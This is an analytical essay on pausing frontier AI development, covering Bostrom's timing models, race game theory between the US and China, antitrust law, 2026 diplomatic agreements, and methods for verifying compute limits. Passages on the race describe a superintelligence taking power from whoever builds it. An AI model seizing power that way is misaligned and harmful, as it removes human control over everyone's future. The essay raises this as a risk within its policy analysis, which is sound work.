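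The best time for a pause is then just after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning quick to build AGI and slow to release it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. The best pause lasts about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could choose when AGI arrived, the best plan in both cases would be to build it as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. They would still launch it 3.7 years earlier than if they had left the timing alone and not paused.

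The burst of progress is an assumption, though, like the 8.3% in Gan's model. It is plausible, since it extends Amodei's point about learning more from better models. But Gan's results suggest that a late pause is much better than an early one only if early research is both less productive and soon out of date. A lab could also easily miss the right time for a late pause. In Gan's scenario, AI covers the second half of the distance to expert level in about three months, and the lab would have to stop during those months, just as its AI was becoming enormously valuable. Scher and colleagues would add that AI able to solve the alignment problem may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

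Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require are both very short versions of slowing down just before deployment. Bostrom's pauses are several times longer, even though he argues for moving faster.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people don't know how dangerous their AI is but can test it. Fixing the launch date in advance then makes little sense, because they should launch early if the AI keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. In one of his scenarios, testing doubles the average wait from a year and a half to three years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly. His tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. His analysis is a good argument for a conditional pause over one with a fixed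 length, though, as he says, tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Better medicine would also make people more patient. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ordinary research would soon eliminate most of the effects of ageing, because most people alive today would still be there to benefit. This partly supports proposals that restrict general-purpose AI but exempt systems for drug discovery. Until such medicine exists, people's interests conflict. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch, while someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to see it. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore move faster.

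### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and says so in his subtitle. Leaving out future people matters enormously because extinction would prevent all of their lives. He notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also sets aside "arcane" questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

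Bostrom does not claim that any policy follows from the models, because nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives. A clumsy pause might come too early and make people unwilling to try again, or exempt the military and push AI development into secret projects. It might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He prefers that a leading developer use some of its lead to work on safety, since that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He admits that the leading developers are now so close together that they have little lead to use.

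In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doesn't think these qualifications are enough. He suspects policymakers will remember the advice to hurry, and that Bostrom can always say he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and leaving the interests of future generations for later.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being without asking what they want. He expects most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked how large a risk of human extinction they would accept for a chance to live a thousand years. Many people care what happens after they die, and Häggström says he does too. Much like Ord, he thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom never mentions consent, which Häggström calls a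 sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset".

Bostrom answered similar complaints from commenters on LessWrong. He wrote "I would not argue that this is the correct stance" about the view that only existing people count. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated moral view, so its implications are worth working out. He pointed out that several of his earlier papers concentrated on future generations instead. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. When a commenter worried that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, he agreed that this was plausible.

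His defence of the method is reasonable, since philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold. But the results depend heavily on the view he chose. Another commenter recalculated the simple timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to benefit future generations. If the risk is 20% today and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. On Bostrom's assumptions, those people could still expect to live another 1,000 years, so many parents would probably accept the sacrifice.

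Bostrom says that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can help them decide. He doubts that the real decision about superintelligence will come from a fully legitimate process, so he thinks it is useful to work out where different people's interests lie. That may be realistic, but the analogy is weak here because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would take the risk for everyone, including people who had said no.

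## Whether rivals would join and stay in

Opponents of a slowdown often say that China would never join one, or would join and cheat. Whether a country would join and comply depends largely on what it could gain by racing while its rival holds back.

Suppose two countries each choose between holding back and racing. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 6. A country that holds back alone gets 0. In the first version of the game, a country that races gets 6 whatever its rival does:

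| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, which exceeds 6 when *p* is above 60%. Neither country wants to cheat here, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, so anything that builds that confidence could be enough to stop the race.

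In the second version, a country that races against a restrained rival gets 12:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Trust reduces the advantage of racing from 6 to 2, but a country would still gain by cheating even if it were certain its rival would hold back, so an agreement would have to change the payoffs.

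Inspections could turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose inspections give each country a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time to start racing too, which leaves both with a payoff of 6. Cheating is then worth 9 on average, less than the 10 each country gets if both hold back, and the victim of a cheat can expect 3 instead of 0. This still requires a lot of trust, since each country should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will too.

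### Who would win the race

Grace thinks people assume the second table without checking. In her bleakest version of the game, building AI always destroys everything both players own. A player who builds gets −11 whatever the rival does, and one who holds back gets −10 or 0, so neither has a reason to build, even if the rival is about to. Her version with a 50% chance of disaster is a stag hunt. With those payoffs, a player should hold back only if the rival is more than 80% likely to do the same.

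Unlike an ordinary arms race, an AI race may have no human winner, which changes the payoffs. A country that wins an ordinary arms race controls its weapons, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses power to it along with everyone else, however good its intentions. Grace adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

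According to Grace, her friends reply that the builders may have a small chance of keeping control, and that whoever does so could shape the whole future. A rival might ignore safety research, or make its present opinions permanent before thinking them through. They argue that even if racing will probably kill everyone, it is worth trying to be first because so much depends on who wins if it doesn't. Grace doubts that foreign values would turn out much worse than local ones, because almost any humans with that much intelligence at their disposal could build a good world.

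Amodei has a less desperate reason to care about the lead. He thinks careful developers can keep control of AI, so he expects the race to have a winner, and he doesn't want it to be an authoritarian state. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people already use in cyberattacks.

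Bessent's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, while Grace's largely does, so both could be right about different stages of the same race. A six-month lead in hacking is useful now, which makes today's contest look like the second table, whereas the same lead in building something nobody can control is worth much less. But a government that believes the risk of losing control is 1% will race even if the true figure is 50%, and its rivals have to plan for that. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, fears that governments afraid of falling behind could tolerate catastrophic risks, and compares the situation to the Manhattan Project.

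### Companies and competition law

AI companies face a similar problem, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Investors add to the pressure to race, since roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the belief that AI will succeed, according to Axios.

Unlike countries, companies answer to a government that can impose the same limit on all of them, but they risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on one among themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could easily count as one. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition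 itself was dangerous.

Each company may still slow down on its own. The antitrust risk begins when one says that it will delay its model if the others delay theirs. David Sacks has suggested that the labs simply agree not to build superintelligence, which would be legally safer if Congress first exempted them from antitrust law. A law that set the pace would avoid most of this risk, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with each other. But an American law can't bind Chinese developers in China.

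### How long a leader could wait alone

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the gap suggests. At first it can copy a great deal, but as it gets closer there is less left to copy, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. In the simplest version of the model,

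catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 13%, the follower catches up in about 12 months. Nobody has measured these quantities. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much diffusion they imply. That catch-up time is twice the six months Scher and colleagues expected.

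A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year, but it would have no lead left at the end. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and puts the spare compute into safety research, the risk falls to 29%. The 29% figure assumes the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes development. If the follower instead keeps developing until it reaches the same level, the risk is 94%.

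Some national rules make matters worse if the rival ignores them. One rule that Gan tests makes researchers work with AI that is some months out of date, much like the wait Amodei wants Congress to require. It lowers the risk from 75% to 68% when there is no rival, but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87% when a rival is racing. The rule slows the leader down late, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a follower that has done less safety research catch up. Gan doesn't model Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, but the result is a good reason to worry about a speed limit that applies in only one country.

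### Gan's agreement game

No government stands above the United States and China to enforce an agreement, so a pause would last only if each country preferred keeping it to breaking it. Gan's game is another prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one successfully breaks out of the pause, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets decisively ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

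Both countries pay for monitoring. If one discovers that the other has resumed development, it can restart its own, and both end up with the 1.0 they would get from racing. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. That threshold is encouragingly low, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Monitoring at that level would deter a government that calculated like Gan's but would offer little protection against one that didn't.

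The response window is the time available to detect a breakout and respond to it. When the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the leader, minus any delay before the leader can restart. If the window shrinks by half, monitoring must be twice as intensive to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time. Each country gains only 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, that is enough only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

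The time a secret project would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, even if both countries obey the rules. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, so a project that starts later has more chips to work with. It would need 12 months if it started when the pause did, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. At month 18.9 of the pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth.

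Gan varies the example, which has a planned pause of 36 months:

| Change to the example | How long both countries have reason to comply |
|---|---|
| No change | Through month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Through month 31.8 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | Through month 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | Through month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Through month 10.9 |
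| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan's game stops applying after month 31.8 because the pause would then end before a secret project could catch up, not because cooperation breaks down. Shared safety research helps because it makes pausing together safer, and therefore more valuable, without changing the reward for a successful breakout.

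### How far to trust the dates

Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the dates also depend on other choices. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only through month 10.8. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If growing compute shortens that time as well, the date can move to month 12.4.

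The assumption about what counts as winning matters most. A breakout succeeds in the game once the follower's AI is better than the leader's frozen AI. But in Gan's own simulation, a follower that gets this far still loses the longer race. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches top-expert level first, in month 39.6. Cheating helps a country only if it can do something valuable with a temporary lead, such as using it against its rival. So Gan's game doesn't settle the dispute between Grace and her friends, because Gan starts from the friends' view and examines whether an agreement could work even then.

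Gan also assumes that a cheating country could run its whole normal programme in secret. If inspectors were watching the large data centres, the country would have only its hidden chips and would probably need longer. On the other hand, the price of monitoring covers only resources, not what a country reveals to its rival by admitting inspectors. That exposure could be a bigger obstacle than the money.

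Fear of AI helps an agreement only up to a point. The threat to restart deters cheating because racing, with a payoff of 1.0, is better than being left behind, with a payoff of 0.6. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with the 80% risk from the simulation, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout at first. After about six months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable. At the usual monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only about three days.

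Even when an agreement can work, the two countries may not reach one. If each expects the other to cheat, each does best by racing, as in the stag hunt.

### What this means for Plan A

Plan A's second halt lasts 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. That is about three times as long as the countries in Gan's main example have reason to comply. When Gan doubled the planned pause to 72 months, in a version of the model where AI develops more slowly, the countries still had reason to comply for only about 19 months. Shared safety research raised that to about 28 months.

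Plan A would also make the two countries more evenly matched, because they raise their ceiling on capabilities together. Gan finds that equals have the hardest time keeping an agreement, because whichever one cheats immediately takes the lead. A pause between equals can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If winning takes a 12-month lead, they have reason to comply through month 12.4, but if six months is enough, they have no reason to comply at all.

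Research transparency could make rivals more or less likely to join a pause and stay in it. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15, so publishing research would presumably shorten it. But publishing also lets each country see what the other is doing, and cheaper monitoring has a large effect in the model.

Plan A's joint control of the chip supply is probably its best answer to Gan. In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute keeps growing. If the governments stopped adding chips during the halt, or kept nearly all new ones where inspectors could see them, a secret project would gain much less by waiting. If the AI Futures Project is right that a country could hide only about 1.5% of its chips, Gan's dates are too pessimistic for Plan A. If countries could hide far more, five years looks too long. Gan suggests requiring faster detection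 as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. Regular renewals might also help, because a country that cheats would lose the benefits of future cooperation.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are still a long way from negotiating anything like Plan A. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that these would be the first such talks under the Trump administration.

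Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published what they had agreed. AI is seventh of the eight items on China's official list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The countries would set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

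The White House fact sheet described the same two steps but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

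These are small versions of the first steps that Scher and colleagues outlined. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it might build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to cheat. The Chinese list includes no inspections and no limit on building AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, published in Russian as Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent the risks of AI and keep it always under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's position. The contrast weakens the claim that China is the only obstacle. But a country that is behind has an obvious interest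 in urging caution on the one ahead, and in that account Xi doesn't offer to slow down or admit inspectors.

Bessent described the most specific result from Shenzhen in a television interview the next day. He first said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, since it could allow an AI system to order a small attack by itself. Bessent quoted no written text to show which version the leaders meant. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and would not slow AI development.

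Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement with China. Gan's model gives some support for combining them, because a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout. But halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the original 12. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply.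 He thinks it is probably many years behind. If it succeeds, American export rules will do much less to limit how many chips it has.

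## Whether cheating could be detected

Gan's game includes a cost for monitoring but doesn't specify what the inspectors would do. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Most plans for verifying an AI agreement start with chips because, unlike ideas, inspectors can count them.

### Following chips from the factory

Developers need enormous amounts of compute to build frontier AI, which is the first reason the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives for checking compute. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China, can make them. Ordinary devices are a poor substitute, because training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to a Plan A estimate cited in Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation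 Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten).

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the possible methods and recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Every chip has to leave a factory, but a secret data centre may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread a training run over many small sites.

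Governments already trace some new chips. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration began requiring AI chipmakers to verify who their customers are, certify how well those customers guard the chips, and have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance. Under Plan A, factories and buyers would also have to register and admit inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax.

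Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on that. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory.

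### Finding the chips that already exist

To track chips already in use, countries would declare their data centres, and foreign inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, since it needs no new technology, only governments willing to let the inspectors in.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most of them are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies.

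Nobody has attempted such a count, and smuggling gives some reason to doubt the sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. IFP thinks the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. On those figures, the smuggled chips would be roughly 3% of the two countries' combined compute, or twice the share that Plan A predicts inspectors will miss.

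That comparison is rough, and smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Many are presumably in Chinese companies' data centres, where Beijing could find them if it wanted a deal. But Kokotajlo worries that Beijing may not know where they all are. Even if it wanted an agreement and told the truth about the missing chips, it could then fail to convince Washington that they weren't in a secret project. He thinks the US should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, because poorly enforced controls encourage smuggling.

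The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the whole world's AI compute, while Alexander writes that the United States could account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. These are shares of different totals. If China has a tenth as much compute as the United States, 1.4% of the world's total is about 15% of China's. The secret project would be no bigger than the AI Futures Project assumes, but an American president would have to sign the deal knowing that about 15% of China's compute, rather than 1.5%, might be missing.

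### What a project with the missing chips could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade. This estimate assumes that progress depends heavily on compute. In its scenario, a Chinese secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. The world has about 200 million by then and uses roughly half of them for AI research, which is 200 times the secret project's total.

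Some critics think a small project could succeed much faster. Kokotajlo answers that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months, so the world would be in even more danger without a deal. This is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, but it is less reassuring about a long halt, because the big companies would have stopped while the secret project kept working.

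A secret project could also do harm long before it reached superintelligence. MIRI's draft limits training to about the amount of computation sixteen H100s could do in two years, according to Scher and colleagues. Working together as efficiently, 500,000 H100s would reach that limit in about half an hour. A government with that much hidden compute could, for example, build new AI for hacking.

### Checking what the chips do

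Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that the owners only run existing models and don't train new ones. Several methods could help:

| Method | How it works | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | The owner records every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample | A computer that both sides trust not to leak secrets |
| Bandwidth limits | Small groups of chips can exchange data freely with each other but send very little outside | Minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors on site |
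| Secure processors | A tamper-proof device beside each chip checks its work | Less than two years to design and test one version, then installation on existing chips |
| Traffic recorders | A device copies the data that enters and leaves a group of chips | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration |

Spot checks work because a large violation takes many separate jobs. If inspectors rerun a random 1% of the jobs, a single false record will probably go undetected, but the chance that 300 false records all go undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Rerunning a job can expose a company's methods or its customers' conversations. A computer that both sides trust could limit that exposure, but Scher and Thiergart call such a computer "a tall order".

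Bandwidth limits can slow training while still letting a model answer questions. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's numbers, while a model answering questions mostly sends out text. Suppose a group of chips can send only ten megabytes a second to the outside. Text would get through easily, but one full update for a model with a trillion numbers, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send, and a training run normally needs many thousands of updates. Researchers are making progress on ways to train with much less communication, which would reduce the limit's effect.

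The estimate for traffic recorders comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a recorder that splits off some of the light in each optical cable. The recorder wouldn't need a processor that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes monitoring equipment made from parts already on sale, for use with existing chips. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure the equipment was wired correctly.

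Alexander says the technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years, which looks optimistic given how few people are working on it. IFP found in August 2026 that none of the main tools was mature and that, even by a generous count, barely 50 people were developing them. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a traffic recorder, the hardware firm Amodo Design graded 17 pieces of engineering that Plan A's approach needs. Only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

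More money would probably help. One rack of the latest AI hardware can cost more than $3 million, which few small research groups can afford to take apart. IFP wants companies and the government to share test hardware and build a pilot data centre where outsiders can verify everything. It also proposes a contest where teams with real chips sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team cheated. Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring hardware for Plan A to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add up to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

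Without these tools, governments that wanted an agreement now would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. IFP warns that pacing could then become "a euphemism for pausing". At least until the technology improves, a slowdown is harder to verify than a shutdown, because inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work instead of only confirming that the machines are off.

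Distinguishing training from running will also become less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting practice tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. An AI that does research on its successor is also just running. Scher and Thiergart focus on large pretraining runs but expect that future agreements may have to cover these activities.

### Spies and whistleblowers

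None of these checks works on a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Governments would look for one using methods they already have, such as satellite images, heat sensors, intercepted messages and informers. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute as they already track nuclear material, though compute will probably be harder to track. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that chips and data centres are the only parts of an AI project that are easy to see from outside, and that research doesn't need many chips.

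People inside a secret project could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects because of their reports, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who report secret AI projects, along with asylum for them and their families. Asylum may matter more than money to someone who works for an authoritarian government.

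Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any facility in another member country at short notice, and the other country can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. Governments could easily find a similar clause in an AI agreement too confrontational to use.

### Research that needs few chips

MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well as training. Scher's 2026 paper examines how inspectors could check this, without deciding which research to forbid.

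The hardest problem is that many useful experiments need little compute. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of them with less compute than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice that many H100s without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight.

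Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips, which are easier for inspectors to notice. Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run and look for methods that nobody knew before the agreement. This would stop people from using secret discoveries in the biggest data centres, though not in hidden ones.

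Inspectors could monitor the researchers themselves. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people could contribute to frontier research. His paper lists 28 possible measures, twelve of which cover organisations that would have to declare themselves to inspectors. An international body could keep full-time auditors at companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, much as American regulators have kept inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems would read the companies' code and pass only suspicious parts to people. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit their results before publishing them. Makers of chip-design software would help check that nobody used it to develop forbidden chips.

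Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for companies, which need investors and customers. It is less informative about a government that secretly breaks the ban, because that government wouldn't prosecute its own researchers.

Secret data centres would escape most of these measures, and Scher considers them the most difficult challenge. They will become a bigger problem as AI learns to do research. At present, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and an expert may reveal it. If AI did the research, the project might need only chips, and few people could report it. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could monitor only systems running on chips they had found.

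An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce if governments signed it before AI automated most research. Amodei says AI has already begun to build its successors, while most of the monitoring technology is still at least a year away. If governments wait for it, they may lose their best human sources, but an early agreement would have to rely more on intrusive inspections.

Scher is uncertain how well these measures would work and warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Monitoring a few large data centres affects few people directly, but reading the work of tens of thousands of scientists is much more invasive and would still miss some small experiments.

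### What a rival could learn

Even a government that intended to obey an agreement could have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A rival could use a full list of data centres to choose targets in a war. Inspectors might learn how the armed forces use AI, or steal a model or training method that had cost billions of dollars. Inspections could also reveal that the country was further behind than its rival thought, which would weaken its position in negotiations.

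In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A can't remove the need for trust, though its supporters hope it will. Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settled disputes, and trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman is right that some trust would remain, but inspections can still reduce how much a country has to take on faith. In Gan's main example, about a one-in-three chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a calculating government.

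Better equipment could protect some of the secrets. Monitoring devices can leak information through radio waves, heat or changes in power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers shields and jammers that would block such leaks, and concludes that the parts for the necessary defences would not be too expensive to make. Inspectors would have to check the shields too, because a shield could interfere with the monitoring.

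Plan A would solve the problem for research by publishing it, which leaves less to steal. Kokotajlo adds that live public logs would reveal a dangerous experiment sooner than monthly visits from auditors, who might not recognise one. Rival companies would know enough to recognise it and have a motive to complain. But a country that leads because of its research would give away much of its lead, and neither country is likely to publish its military work. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI-enabled devices in weapons. So the promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans would be involved in military decisions, may be harder to verify than a limit on data centres.

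Toby Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets during the Cold War. Someone eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see them. Neither country had to let the other inspect a working bomber. Ord says people come up with ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time, whereas many who call AI verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. He suggests that two countries could destroy equal amounts of chips in a similar way.

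Destroying chips would prove that a country had given up some of its compute, but it would reassure a rival less than destroying bombers, because chips are much smaller and the rival would be less sure how many were left. This approach wouldn't work for software. A country could delete a model in front of inspectors, but it couldn't prove that it had no other copy, and its researchers would still know how to build another. Ord's example is therefore a good reason to keep looking for ways to verify limits on hardware, but it offers much less hope for verifying limits on research.

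### After inspectors find a violation

Inspectors would first have to decide whether they had found a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if one side treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The two sides would need to test the equipment for common false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate an alarm. Each step of the investigation would reveal more information, until they could tell whether the cause was error or malice.

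Under Plan A, most disputes would go to diplomats. Suppose a Chinese company tries a training method that Americans consider dangerous, and the Chinese regulator allows it. The US government could protest, threaten tariffs or restrict trade. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a deal, because countries would learn what the others were doing but the most powerful ones would decide what was allowed. Setting clearer rules in advance would help, although nobody can foresee every dangerous experiment.

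As a last resort, each country could disable the other's newer data centres. Chips made after the deal might stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. Kokotajlo wants disabling or seizing data centres to be very expensive for both sides, so that neither country does it over an ordinary trade dispute.

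The expense also makes the threat less believable. The researcher Tom Davidson points out that a country might let its rival cheat rather than lose its own data centres in retaliation. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen, especially if the rival had a fairly convincing argument that its AI was safe. He thinks a country would still act if it expected to lose all its power. But the more its economy depended on AI, the more frightened it would have to be before it acted.

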